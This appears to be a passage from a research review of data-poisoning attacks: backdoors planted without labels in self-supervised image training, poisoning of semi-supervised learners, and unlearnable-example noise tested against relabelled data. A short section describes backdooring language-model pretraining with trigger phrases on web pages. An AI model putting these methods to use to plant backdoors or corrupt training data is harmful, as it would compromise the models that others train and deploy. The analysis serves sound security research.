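The term in the sum is 1 if picture *i* belongs to class *c* and 0 otherwise. If 87 of 100 poisoned pictures show trucks, the rate is 87%. An attacker who knows the labels can always reach 100%. When Wang and colleagues chose pictures at random, the rate was 10.70% on CIFAR-10 and 1.71% on the 100-class subset of ImageNet.

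In their clustering method, the attacker first trains an encoder on the unlabelled pictures by contrastive learning, or downloads one. K-means then groups the pictures by their encoded features. On CIFAR-10, the groups ranged from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 pictures, and larger groups tended to mix more classes. The attacker therefore takes the smallest group with at least *M* pictures and adds the trigger to *M* of them at random.

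K-means depends on its starting positions, and on CIFAR-10 this made the attack unreliable. With ten clusters, the class consistency rate averaged 82%, but it varied widely and sometimes fell to about 20%. The attacker can't measure the rate without labels, so they may not be able to tell a bad run from a good one. Ten is also the true number of classes, which the attacker may not know. Wang and colleagues estimated it with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer pictures are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The score was highest for 11 clusters, which gave about the same rate as ten. With 5, 15 or 20 clusters, the average rate fell to between 70% and 74%.

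Their other method, contrastive selection, involves no random starting positions. For each picture *x*, the attacker finds the *M* pictures with the most similar features, called *P*<sub>x</sub>, and the *M* next most similar, called *N*<sub>x</sub>. The picture's score is the difference between the two totals:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{x^+\in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+)-\sum_{x'\in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

Here *f* gives the encoder's features, and the product of two sets of features measures their similarity. The attacker finds the picture with the highest score and poisons the *M* pictures nearest to it.

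Subtracting the second total favours groups with a clear edge. Suppose *M* is 3. One picture has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to its three nearest neighbours, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to the next three, so its score is 2.6 − 0.7 = 1.9. Another picture is in the middle of a dense cluster, with similarities of 0.95 to each of its three nearest neighbours and 0.9 to each of the next three. Its neighbours are closer, but its score is only 2.85 − 2.7 = 0.15. An attacker who added the trigger there would mark an arbitrary part of the cluster and leave similar pictures around it without the trigger.

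On the ImageNet subset, removing this second total cut the class consistency rate from 99.72% to 38.75% and the attack success rate against SimCLR from 74.46% to 1.79%, close to guessing. On CIFAR-10, removing it made the group purer, raising the class consistency rate from 90.41% to 98.33%, but slightly lowered the attack success rate, from 88.21% to 82.48%. A pure group therefore helps, but other factors also affect the attack's success.

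Wang and colleagues justify the score with mutual information, the measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They let *S* be 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for any other, and argue that the attacker should choose the group that maximises:

$$I(X;S)=H(X)-H(X\mid S)$$

*X* is the picture and *H* measures uncertainty. Taken literally, this formula can't separate good groups from bad ones. Once the attacker has chosen a group, the picture determines *S*, so *I*(*X*; *S*) depends only on the group's size. With 6% of the pictures poisoned, it is about 0.33 bits whether the group is all trucks or a random mixture. The mutual information between *S* and the class does vary, but the attacker would need labels to calculate it. The score probably works instead because contrastive learning tends to give pictures of the same class similar features.

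### How close the attack comes to one with labels

Wang and colleagues put a small patch on 6% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 0.6% of those in the ImageNet subset, and tested four methods of training without labels. The fourth, Barlow Twins, matches two views of each image without pushing different images apart. The table gives attack success rates.

| Dataset and training method | Random selection | Clustering | Contrastive selection |
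|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 14.93% | 98.80% | 88.21% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 9.02% | 44.00% | 62.07% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 6.12% | 47.87% | 41.35% |
| CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins | 12.22% | 19.66% | 44.30% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), SimCLR | 1.17% | 40.30% | 74.46% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), MoCo v2 | 0.91% | 12.26% | 50.44% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), BYOL | 6.51% | 23.65% | 72.38% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), Barlow Twins | 0.93% | 19.79% | 73.85% |

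Contrastive selection and clustering both beat random selection in every row. Contrastive selection beat clustering in six of the eight comparisons, including all four on the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 clustering figures also come from a lucky run, with a class consistency rate of 86.93%. Wang and colleagues treat it as the good case and compare it with a bad run at 45.48%.

For SimCLR they also ran what they call an oracle, an attacker who knows the labels and puts the same trigger on the same number of pictures, all from one class. They ran it once on the class that clustering had mostly picked and once on the class that contrastive selection had picked.

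| Dataset and selection method | Without labels | Oracle, same class | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clustering | 98.80% | 99.60% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 88.21% | 95.34% | 7.13 |
| ImageNet (100 classes), clustering | 40.30% | 53.53% | 13.23 |
| ImageNet (100 classes), contrastive | 74.46% | 74.99% | 0.53 |

The paper's claim that contrastive selection comes within 1% of the oracle when the trainer uses SimCLR holds on the ImageNet subset but not on CIFAR-10, where the gap is more than seven points. For clustering, the gap is small on CIFAR-10 and large on the ImageNet subset. The paper reports no ranges for these figures, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

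The choice of class mattered as much as the labels did. On the ImageNet subset, the oracle, which had perfect labels, succeeded 74.99% of the time on one class and 53.53% on the other. Contrastive selection, without any labels, did better than the oracle did on the harder class. A real attacker with labels could try several classes and keep the best, so the oracle's results aren't an upper limit on what labels could achieve.

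On CIFAR-10, the attack was much weaker against BYOL and Barlow Twins than against SimCLR. On the ImageNet subset, contrastive selection did about as well against both of them as against SimCLR, and it did worst against MoCo v2. SimCLR and MoCo v2 push different pictures apart, while BYOL and Barlow Twins do not, so this feature doesn't seem to explain the weaker results on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues ran the oracle only against SimCLR, so it is unclear whether labels would have helped against the other methods. Saha and colleagues' attacker knew the labels and also had less success against MoCo v2 than against BYOL, which suggests that the training method accounts for some of the difference.

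The trigger can do harm without sending pictures to one class. When the trainer used Barlow Twins on CIFAR-10, the attack with clustering-based selection had a success rate of only 19.66%. But the model classified 40.26% of the triggered pictures correctly, compared with 75.33% under random selection. The errors were spread over many classes, which would suit an attacker who only wants the model to fail.

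The attacker's encoder doesn't have to be trained the same way as the trainer's model. Wang and colleagues selected pictures with four different encoders and trained SimCLR on the results. With clustering, the attack succeeded at least 84.80% of the time for every encoder. With contrastive selection, the success rate ranged from 97.24% for a BYOL encoder to 59.16% for a Barlow Twins encoder, whose selected group had a class consistency rate of only 65.44%. Once the attacker had an encoder, selecting the pictures took about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

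A poison rate of 6% is high for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues varied the rate on CIFAR-10 from 2% to 10% and found success rates above 50% throughout. At the highest rates, contrastive selection approached 100% success, while clustering became weaker, presumably because it had to use larger and more mixed clusters. Saha and colleagues, who knew the class, found that their attack had almost no effect at 0.05%. The no-label attack therefore seems realistic for someone who hosts a copy of a whole dataset, as Wang and colleagues assume, but much less realistic for someone who can add only a few pictures.

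### Losing the choice of target

An attacker without labels can't decide in advance what the backdoor will do. For example, an attacker who wants a camera to mistake intruders for delivery drivers needs pictures of delivery drivers. Clustering or contrastive selection will return whichever group stands out most in the encoder's features, which may be something unrelated, such as parked cars.

Changing the encoder can also change the class that the backdoor targets. Wang and colleagues compared the groups that different encoders and methods selected from CIFAR-10. Some pairs of groups shared as much as 74% of their images, and others shared none. Groups with high overlap had the same majority class, but a different encoder can select a group with a different majority class.

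With everyday photographs, the attacker could identify the target by looking at the chosen group and seeing that it consists mostly of ships. An attacker who wanted a different target could look through the other clusters for a suitable one. This is far less work than labelling the whole dataset, but it reintroduces human judgement. It would fail for the electron-microscope images in Wang and colleagues' example, where the attacker lacks the expertise to recognise what a group has in common.

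Wang and colleagues count whichever class receives the most triggered pictures as the target. Their comparison with the oracle therefore shows that an attacker without labels can create a backdoor of similar strength, but it doesn't show that the attacker can choose which class the backdoor targets.

### When the trainer's model guesses the labels

In semi-supervised learning, the model guesses labels for unlabelled examples. These guesses are called pseudo-labels, and training treats each one as a real label once the model is confident enough about the example. An attacker who supplies unlabelled pictures can't label them directly, so the attacker has to make sure the model guesses the label the attack needs.

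Carlini shows how this can make a simple attack fail. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain airplane as a bird and adds a picture of the airplane to the unlabelled data. The model has learned from labelled airplanes, so it recognises this one and gives it the pseudo-label "airplane", which only confirms the correct answer.

Carlini's attack adds a chain of unlabelled pictures that blend gradually from a bird the trainer has labelled to an airplane, so that the model carries the bird label along the chain to the airplane. In one run, the model classified the first picture in the chain as a bird after about 10 passes through the data, and the last after about 80. The attack succeeded against FixMatch, a leading method at the time, in seven of eight attempts on CIFAR-10 when the chain made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data.

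The chain can break if its pictures are too far apart. The best spacing was three times as dense near the labelled bird as near the airplane. When Carlini kept the same poison rate but put far fewer pictures near the airplane, all eight attempts failed. The label typically spread about nine-tenths of the way along the chain and stopped.

In the next experiment, the attacker had no knowledge of the labelled data. The attacker still picked a picture of a bird, but one the trainer hadn't labelled. The model gave the bird and the airplane the same label, as intended, but usually the label was neither "bird" nor "airplane". By chance, the model had become confident that one of the blended pictures in the middle of the chain was something else, perhaps a frog, and that label spread to both ends.

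To make the model more likely to predict "bird", Carlini connected the first bird to several others with further chains. The attack then succeeded against FixMatch in four of eight attempts on CIFAR-10 and five of eight on house numbers, using ten times as much poison as before. All of these attacks at least made the model misclassify the target. As with the no-label backdoor, missing information reduced the attacker's control over the result more than it prevented damage. The samples are small, though, because a single FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor.

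Backdoor attackers face the same problem with many pictures at once. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) first tested older attacks against five semi-supervised methods. In each test they altered 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, or 0.2% of the training data, all of them unlabelled.

One of these attacks, DeHiB, uses pictures from all classes. The attacker adds adversarial noise that should make a model classify each picture as the target class, and then adds the trigger. If the trainer's model gives all the pictures the target label, it will learn to connect that label with the trigger. But semi-supervised training shifts the pictures, changes their colours and cuts pieces out of them, which disrupts the noise. The model then gives different pseudo-labels to a cat and a truck that carry the same trigger. Against FixMatch, DeHiB's success rate was 35.8%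 when the attacker could use the trainer's labelled data to compute the noise, and 0.9% otherwise.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the poisoned pictures should belong to the target class. If that class is "cat" and the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of cats, the model learns to recognise cats from the clean labelled data and correctly gives the poisoned pictures the pseudo-label "cat". The model then has a group of pictures that share a label and a simple pattern, so it can learn to link the label to the pattern instead of to the features of a cat.

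Even with correct pseudo-labels, a small patch on pictures of the target class succeeded only 10.2% of the time against FixMatch, because the training often cut the patch out. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore used a faint repeating grid across the whole picture, so that any remaining part still contains the pattern. With 0.2% of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in most of their tests.

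One threat model assumes an attacker who knows the classes of the task but has neither the trainer's labels nor any of the training data. This attacker can still collect examples of a class, for instance by photographing cats. The attack needs no access to a labelled dataset, but the attacker has to know what the target class looks like, which amounts to labelling the poison by eye.

A group chosen by contrastive selection might work here too. If 90% of its pictures show trucks, a reasonably accurate model would give most of them the same pseudo-label. Neither Carlini nor Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this. The rarer pictures in the group would also weaken the link between the trigger and the label, much as they did for DeHiB.

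### Language-model pretraining

Language models learn much of what they know in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. These documents have no class labels for an attacker to read. Wang and colleagues cite Common Crawl, a collection of about three billion web pages that OpenAI used for its GPT models.

The lack of labels hinders an attacker less with text than with pictures, because the text itself contains the answer that the model must predict. An attacker who writes a web page can include both a trigger phrase and the words that should follow it, and so can choose the planted behaviour directly, without finding a group of similar documents. This resembles the dirty-label attack in BadNets, where the attacker controlled both the picture and its label.

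In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. Percentages can therefore be misleading for pretraining, since the same number of documents is only a tenth of the share in a dataset ten times as large. Saha and colleagues had earlier suggested, but didn't test, that a few hundred poisoned pictures of one class might be enough in a much larger unlabelled dataset.

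## What survives when the trainer labels the data differently

A company that scrapes pictures needs classes to train an ordinary classifier, and these may differ from the owner's. It can merge the owner's classes, labelling maples, oaks and willows all as "trees", or split them, dividing "cat" into breeds. It can also group the pictures by a different property, such as whether they show indoor or outdoor scenes.

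Label-guided noise works because it predicts the label, so its chances under new labels depend on how well it predicts those. Mutual information measures this:

$$I(N;Y')=H(Y')-H(Y'\mid N)$$

*N* is the noise pattern on a picture, *Y*′ is the trainer's label, and *H* again measures uncertainty.

### A worked example in bits

CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes in 20 groups of five. *Grafit* (2020), a paper on learning fine distinctions from broad labels, gives the example of large carnivores, a group made up of bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. The classes are equally common, so identifying one of them takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and identifying a group takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits. Suppose the attacker gives every class, or every group, its own pattern:

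| The noise follows | The trainer uses | Bits in the trainer's label | Bits the noise supplies | Best accuracy from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | 20 groups | 4.32 | 4.32 | 100% |
| 20 groups | 100 classes | 6.64 | 4.32 | 20% |
| 100 classes | Two equal classes unrelated to the owner's | 1 | 0 | 50% |

If the trainer merges classes, each original class's pattern still determines the new label. If the trainer splits groups into finer classes, a group's pattern leaves five possible labels, and the model must get the remaining 2.32 bits from the image. The noise carries no information about labels unrelated to the owner's classes, for which chance accuracy is 50%.

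Many real changes fall between these cases. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) sorted CIFAR-100's fine classes into a second set of broad ones, and found that models learned the fine classes about equally well from either set. Suppose an owner gives all large carnivores one pattern, while the trainer puts leopards, lions and tigers in one class and bears and wolves in another. Always answering "cat" for that pattern would then be right 60% of the time, and the pattern would leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the trainer's label.

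By this count, an owner who can't foresee the trainer's classes should label as finely as possible. If each person in a set of face pictures has a separate pattern, that pattern also predicts anything that stays the same for that person, such as eye colour, but not whether the person is smiling.

Assigning patterns by finer labels covers more of the trainer's possible choices, but the model has fewer pictures from which to learn each pattern. In CIFAR-100, a group's pattern would appear on 2,500 training pictures and a class's pattern on 500. If every picture had its own pattern, the noise would determine every possible label, but the model could do no more than memorise each pattern. Huang and colleagues' network learned normally when each picture had its own random noise.

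Merging classes can also make part of Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted noise ineffective. If the attacker gives lions the features of tigers and the trainer labels both "large carnivore", the false features still predict the correct label. This should be rare, since only 4 of the 99 classes that could be paired with a given class are in the same group.

### Merging in practice

Chen and colleagues merged the classes of five datasets by encoding the class names with CLIP's text encoder, grouping them into 20 clusters with k-means, and treating each cluster as a single class. They made the noise from ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and applied it to the other datasets, so the pictures changed even in the results before merging. The table gives the percentage of its clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 kept, first with the original classes and then with the merged ones. These percentages are calculated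 from the accuracies they report.

| Dataset | TUE | *Unlearnable Clusters* | Chen and colleagues' generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 37% → 55% | 32% → 46% | 7% → 17% |
| Flowers | 68% → 70% | 74% → 82% | 18% → 39% |
| Cars | 15% → 35% | 18% → 35% | 17% → 34% |
| Food | 39% → 52% | 73% → 69% | 26% → 30% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 47% → 71% | 68% → 74% | 32% → 51% |

The model kept more of its accuracy after merging in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Noise can predict the merged label perfectly and still do less harm, partly because the merged task is easier to guess. A random guess is right 0.25% of the time among 397 scenes and 5% of the time among 20 clusters. Merging also makes some wrong answers correct. A model that takes a clean picture of a Persian cat for a Siamese is wrong about the breed but right if both are now labelled "cat". The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the first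 row of the CIFAR-100 example, even for TUE, whose noise follows the original classes.

Chen and colleagues say that merging also made the clean data harder to learn, but this held in only 8 of their 15 comparisons on three small networks. In the other seven, including every test on cars and scenes, clean accuracy rose. Judging the poison by raw accuracy alone would therefore be misleading.

### Labels the attacker never saw

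*Unlearnable Clusters* first tested four older attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks stopped a ResNet-18 from learning when they used the trainer's ten labels. When the attacker used an ImageNet surrogate and the ImageNet labels it predicted for the same pictures, the noise no longer protected the pictures.

The main experiments, from 2023, used six datasets, three network architectures, ten clusters and a budget of 16/255. They included five older attacks for comparison: synthetic noise, error-minimising noise, two kinds of adversarial noise and DeepConfuse, which generates noise with a neural network. All five used labels predicted by a surrogate. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-18.

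| Dataset | Clean | Five older attacks | *Unlearnable Clusters* | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 62.31% | 50.86–54.70% | 12.21% | 4.69% |
| Cars | 67.18% | 51.11–54.43% | 33.57% | 4.74% |
| Flowers | 67.18% | 50.58–52.74% | 35.55% | 10.07% |
| Food | 78.97% | 73.13–75.47% | 55.29% | 19.07% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 43.08% | 34.41–38.51% | 20.38% | 3.89% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 77.76% | 55.12–74.69% | 54.80% | 39.78% |

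The paper claims that both versions beat the older attacks "by a huge margin consistently". The CLIP version did beat them consistently, leaving lower accuracy than every older attack in all 18 combinations of dataset and network. The default version did so in 16. The exceptions were flowers with an EfficientNet-B1, where it left 42.28% accuracy compared with 41.65% for one of the adversarial attacks, and the ImageNet subset with a RegNetX, where it left 56.10% compared with 49.88% for DeepConfuse. The default version's margin was not always huge either, since it beat DeepConfuse by only 0.32 points on the same subset with a ResNet-18.

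CLIP improved on the default surrogate in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was cars with an EfficientNet-B1, where the default version left 13.92% and the CLIP version 15.33%.

### Separating the labels from the surrogate

The comparison is weaker evidence about relabelling than it seems, because it changed two things at once. The older attacks normally use the true labels and a surrogate trained on the dataset they are poisoning. Here they used an ImageNet surrogate, with its predictions in place of the true labels. If their noise fails, the cause may be either the labels or the surrogate.

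A cleaner experiment would keep the trainer on the 37 pet breeds and make four versions of each older attack:

| | True breed labels | Predicted ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on pets | The usual attack | Tests the change of labels alone |
| Surrogate trained on ImageNet | Tests the change of surrogate alone | The attack in *Unlearnable Clusters* |

The attacker could use the ImageNet surrogate with breed labels by keeping its feature layers and training a new final layer on the breeds. For the opposite combination, the attacker could train a network on the pet pictures to reproduce the ImageNet model's predictions. If the noise works in both cells on the left and fails in both on the right, the labels are responsible.

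Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise offers a partial answer, because its patterns don't come from a surrogate. With predicted labels on the pets, it left a ResNet-18 at 52.60%. A poor surrogate can't have spoiled the patterns in this case, but it could have done harm by supplying bad labels.

The result on the ImageNet subset is harder to explain. Synthetic noise left accuracy at 74.69%, only three points below the clean figure, whereas in Yu and colleagues' own test on 100 ImageNet classes, with true labels, it had left 11.0%. The surrogate had been trained on exactly the classes in the subset, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about three-quarters of unseen ImageNet pictures correctly. The surrogate's predictions should therefore agree with the trainer's labels most of the time, and the older attacks should have been nearly as strong as usual.

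The paper describes the predicted labels as highly inconsistent with the original ones, which is surprising for this dataset. Either the predictions were much worse than usual or something besides the labels weakened the older attacks. The table is good evidence that *Unlearnable Clusters* works without the trainer's labels, but weaker evidence that changed labels alone defeat the older methods, at least until someone runs the four-way test.

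The CIFAR-10 demonstration has a similar problem. ImageNet's classes are mostly narrower than CIFAR-10's, so if the ImageNet labels were accurate, the trainer would only be merging classes, and the noise should still predict the new label. Huang and colleagues' noise from matched ImageNet classes worked on CIFAR-10. But a surrogate trained on large photographs may give tiny pictures of trucks many different labels, some of which it also gives to cars or ships. The noise for one of those shared labels would then appear in several of the trainer's classes.

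### Merging breeds and changing the number of clusters

*Unlearnable Clusters* also changed the trainer's labels without changing the method. The trainer fed the names of the 37 breeds to BERT, a language model that turns text into features, and used k-means to merge them into different numbers of classes, from five upwards. Both versions of the noise kept a ResNet-18's accuracy close to random guessing for every number of classes.

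This test is harder than it may appear, because a model that can't tell one terrier from another might still tell cats from dogs, and it would get credit for that once the classes are merged. But the merged classes came from the wording of the breed names. BERT might put two breeds together because both names begin with "American", though the animals look different. Classes like that are difficult to learn from any pictures, so the labels could account for some of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues also merged by name, but with CLIP, whose text features match pictures. In their tests, which used half the budget, the same kind of noise held up less well.

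The attacker has to choose the number of clusters without knowing how many classes the trainer will use. *Unlearnable Clusters* tested 5 to 40 clusters on the pets. Protection was weakest with five, though still better than the older attacks gave. From ten upwards it changed little and tended to improve, apart from a slight dip at 35. An attacker who guesses too high therefore seems to lose little, but does have to train a separate generator for every cluster.

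### Two commercial services

An outsider can't know what network a commercial service trains, how it alters the pictures or when it stops. *Unlearnable Clusters* tested Microsoft Azure and Baidu's PaddlePaddle with poisoned pictures of cars, using the fastest training setting on each.

| Noise on the cars | Azure | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.45% | 83.74% |
| Five older attacks | 39.47–44.06% | 41.88–47.59% |
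| *Unlearnable Clusters*, ImageNet surrogate | 36.40% | 30.96% |
| *Unlearnable Clusters*, CLIP surrogate (ResNet-50) | 26.97% | 25.79% |
| *Unlearnable Clusters*, CLIP surrogate (vision transformer) | 22.47% | 11.49% |

The attacks ranked in the same order as in the laboratory, and a stronger CLIP surrogate helped on both services. But the advantage varied greatly between services. On Azure, the default version left accuracy only three points lower than DeepConfuse did. On PaddlePaddle, the older attacks roughly halved accuracy despite using the wrong labels.

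Azure's model trained on clean data was right less than half the time, perhaps because of the fast setting, so poisoning had less room to lower its accuracy. The results also cover only one dataset, on services as they were in 2023.

### Ten patterns for 37 breeds

On pets, the CLIP version left clean accuracy at 4.69%, close to the 2.7% expected from guessing. This is puzzling because ten patterns supply at most 3.32 of the 5.21 bits needed to identify one of 37 equally common breeds, so the model has to learn the rest from the animals.

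One explanation is that the noise is only a partial shortcut. The model could use the noise pattern to narrow 37 breeds to about four, then use the picture to choose among them. If Persians and Siamese were in one cluster and boxers in another, it would learn to tell a Persian from a Siamese but would have little need to tell either from a boxer. A clean picture has no noise pattern, so the model couldn't narrow the choice this way. If it picked one of the ten clusters at random and always identified the breed when the cluster was correct, it would score 10%.

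That is not far from the 12.21% that the default version left. The CLIP version's 4.69% would fit a model that picks the right breed within the correct cluster slightly less than half the time. This explanation also fits the high accuracy on test pictures with the added noise, which contain both cues the model learned to use.

The other explanation is that the noise displaces the features, so the model learns the breeds in one region of feature space while clean pictures lie in another. In their slides for *Unlearnable Clusters*, the researchers compare the noise to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model when added to any picture. They describe such noise as able to "overwrite" what the picture shows and also to work "independently" of it, so their account is consistent with both explanations.

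The cluster-number results partly support the shortcut account. If the noise only identifies a cluster, the score from random choice falls from 20% with five clusters to 10% with ten and 2.5% with 40. Protection was weakest with five clusters, but it changed little beyond ten, where the shortcut account predicts a further fall in the score.

Results on other datasets show that neither mechanism was complete. Even with CLIP, a ResNet-18 reached 19.07% on food and 39.78% on the ImageNet subset, well above 10%. Those models must have learned some of the differences between clusters from the pictures, even though the noise already supplied them.

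Two further tests could separate the explanations. In one, the attacker would give the same ten clusters ten of Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns, which identify the cluster equally well but aren't designed to move features anywhere in particular. If clean accuracy fell as much, the shortcut alone would be enough to explain the damage. In the other, the attacker would keep the optimised patterns but assign them at random, so that a pattern no longer indicated the cluster. Any remaining damage must then come from displacement. For now, a mixture of shortcut and displacement seems most likely.

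A trainer who splits the owner's classes into finer ones may get a model that has learned many small distinctions and few large ones. For example, the noise for large carnivores narrows the label to five candidates. The model must learn to tell those five apart, but it may not learn to tell a lion from a lorry.

### When the new labels cut across the old

Face pictures make cross-cutting easy to study because each one can have many independent labels. In *MTL-UE* (2025), Yu, Xia and colleagues, a different team from the one behind synthetic noise, used CelebA, a collection of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They made noise meant to spoil the first few attributes on the list, then repeated this with more and more attributes. They used the altered pictures to train a multi-task model, which predicts all the attributes at once, and single-task models, which each predict one.

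Most older attacks grew stronger as the first few attributes were added, then weakened as more were added. With all 40 attributes, they failed almost completely against single-task models. Multi-task models were more vulnerable. Yu, Xia and colleagues attribute this to the features that the tasks share, which make it easier for the model to learn similar shortcuts.

Noise that predicts 40 unrelated attributes has a lot to encode. An attacker who gave every combination its own pattern would need 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, far more than there are pictures. Yu, Xia and colleagues instead made separate patterns for each attribute and tried two ways to combine them:

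- Averaging the patterns leaves each one very faint. With a budget of 8/255 and 40 attributes, a single pattern contributes at most a fifth of one colour step.
- Putting each pattern in its own patch keeps it at full strength but confines it to a small part of the picture. With 40 equal patches, each gets 2.5% of the area.

Putting the noise in patches worked better than averaging it. Yu, Xia and colleagues measured how much a trained model's features varied, relative to their average, among pictures with the same value of an attribute. The figure was 5.36 for clean data, 5.18 for averaged autoregressive noise and 1.73 for the same kind of noise in patches. A shortcut needs to make the pictures in a class more alike, and the averaged patterns barely did this. But the patches also weakened as they got smaller.

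Their own method learns a vector for each value of each attribute. A generator combines the vectors for a picture's 40 labels with features of the picture and produces one noise pattern within the budget. Two extra loss terms keep the vectors for different values well apart and reduce overlap between attributes. They report that the method outperforms the older attacks across four datasets and five network architectures.

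The attacker must know all 40 attributes, and the noise targets only those, so this doesn't solve the problem of an owner who faces unknown labels. Yu, Xia and colleagues present partial protection as a feature, because it lets the owner make some tasks unlearnable and keep others learnable. This nearly confirms the last row of the CIFAR-100 example, since noise aimed at some labels can leave others on the same pictures usable. That is a gap for an owner who wants to prevent all uses.

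Attributes are seldom independent, so noise for one reveals something about another, but usually not much. Suppose two attributes each split the faces in half and agree on 70% of them. Noise that identifies the first attribute perfectly then provides only 0.12 bits of the one bit needed to identify the second.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) found a similar weakness on Taskonomy, a dataset that labels the same pictures for many tasks. Error-minimising noise had no significant effect on a multi-task model trained to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide pictures into regions. The paper attributes this to conflicts between the tasks, because noise that lowers the loss for one may not lower it for another. On CelebA, however, error-minimising noise was the second most effective of the older methods against multi-task models. This may be because CelebA's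 forty yes-or-no questions about faces have more in common than scene classification and depth estimation do.

### Generators trained on other labels

Generators that learn from one set of labels and then poison pictures intended for another give the attacker more promising results. Qu and colleagues tested scene recognition on Taskonomy with a budget of 8/255. A model trained on clean pictures was right 71.0% of the time. Random noise reduced this to 69.4%, and three earlier methods did about as little harm, leaving accuracy between 68.1% and 69.8%.

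Qu and colleagues' generator left accuracy at 45.2%, even though they trained it only on tasks where a model outlines an object the user points to. When they trained it on segmentation, object detection and human poses instead, accuracy fell to 33.0%. Neither version used scene labels.

This result is consistent with the idea that noise can't predict labels that cut across the ones it was made from, because scenes and objects are related. A bed suggests a bedroom, and a sink suggests a kitchen or bathroom, so noise that follows objects can still reveal something about the scene, or damage the features a model needs to recognise it. The result is much better evidence that poisoning survives relabelling when the new labels are related to the old ones than when they are unrelated. A model that is right a third of the time may also still be of some use.

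Li et al. make a bolder claim for their generator. They train it on one dataset and apply it to another with different pictures and different classes, and report that models trained on the result do no better than random guessing. The part of the training that aligns the noise with the first dataset's class labels lowers this loss:

$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_k\exp(S_{i,k})}$$

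*S*<sub>i,k</sub> measures how similar the noise on picture *i* is to an encoded version of class label *k*. The loss is low when the noise on each of the *B* pictures in a batch resembles the picture's own label *y*<sub>i</sub> more than any other label. The generator presumably produces similar noise for new pictures that look alike, so the noise should follow the new classes if those also depend on appearance.

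Li et al.'s test, however, changed the dataset rather than relabelling the same pictures, and the trainer used each new dataset's own ordinary classes. A trainer who relabels may choose classes that group unlike things together or separate things that look nearly the same. *MUGEN* (September 2026) still cites Li et al.'s generator and Chen and colleagues' as the ones that extend protection to other sets of labels, but of the two, only Chen and colleagues' was tested by keeping the same pictures and merging their classes.

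A direct test would take little effort. An attacker could poison CIFAR-100 once, and the trainer could then train separately with labels from its 100 classes, its 20 standard groups and the alternative groups from *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them*. The pictures, noise and network would stay the same, so any difference in damage would come from the labels. The trainer should also train on clean pictures with each set of labels, since some sets of classes are easier to learn than others.

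### New labels on a poisoned encoder

Relabelling should help least when the trainer adds labels only after training the encoder. He et al. tested this by training SimCLR on poisoned pictures, then fitting the linear probe to clean pictures with different labels from STL-10, another collection of everyday photographs in ten classes.

| Encoder trained on | Probe trained and tested on | Clean encoder | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
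|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 16.7% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 78.2% | 43.1% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | STL-10 | 82.0% | 67.8% | 71.6% |

The damage carried over in every case, and the sample-wise noise, made without labels, did more harm than the class-wise noise. This is the best support so far for the argument that a trainer can't fix a bad feature extractor by relabelling the data. The probes used clean pictures and correct labels, so the fault must lie in the features.

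How much accuracy carried over depended on the dataset. With sample-wise noise, the CIFAR-10 encoder kept 49% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, 55% on STL-10 and only 35% on CIFAR-100. Telling 100 classes apart probably requires finer features, so losing some of them would reduce accuracy more. The ImageNet encoder lost less, keeping 70% of its accuracy on its own classes and 83% on each of the other two datasets, so a trainer would still have a fairly good model for those two.

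Both He et al. and Li et al. changed the pictures along with the labels. CIFAR-100 contains animals and objects that were not in the encoder's training data, and even a probe on the clean encoder scored only 47.2%, compared with 63.6% for one on an encoder trained on CIFAR-100. To isolate the effect of the labels, the trainer could test a single poisoned encoder on CIFAR-100 with two probes, one for the 100 classes and one for the 20 groups.

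The poison did not remove everything the encoder could have learned. The probe's accuracy of 16.7% on CIFAR-100 is almost 17 times chance, and its 43.1% on STL-10 is more than four times chance. The remaining features might be enough for a trainer who needs only a rough classification.

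## What survives when the trainer switches between supervised and contrastive learning

A trainer who keeps the owner's labels can still switch between supervised and contrastive learning, and will keep whichever model works best.

Wang and colleagues, who developed AUE and AAP, compared both families of attack on this basis in 2024. The attacker and the trainer both used a ResNet-18, and the attacker added noise to the whole training set with a budget of 8/255. The trainer used ordinary supervised learning or one of four contrastive methods: SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. Each contrastive run took 1,000 passes through the data, compared with 200 for supervised learning, and ended with a linear probe trained on the poisoned images.

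### Worst-case accuracy

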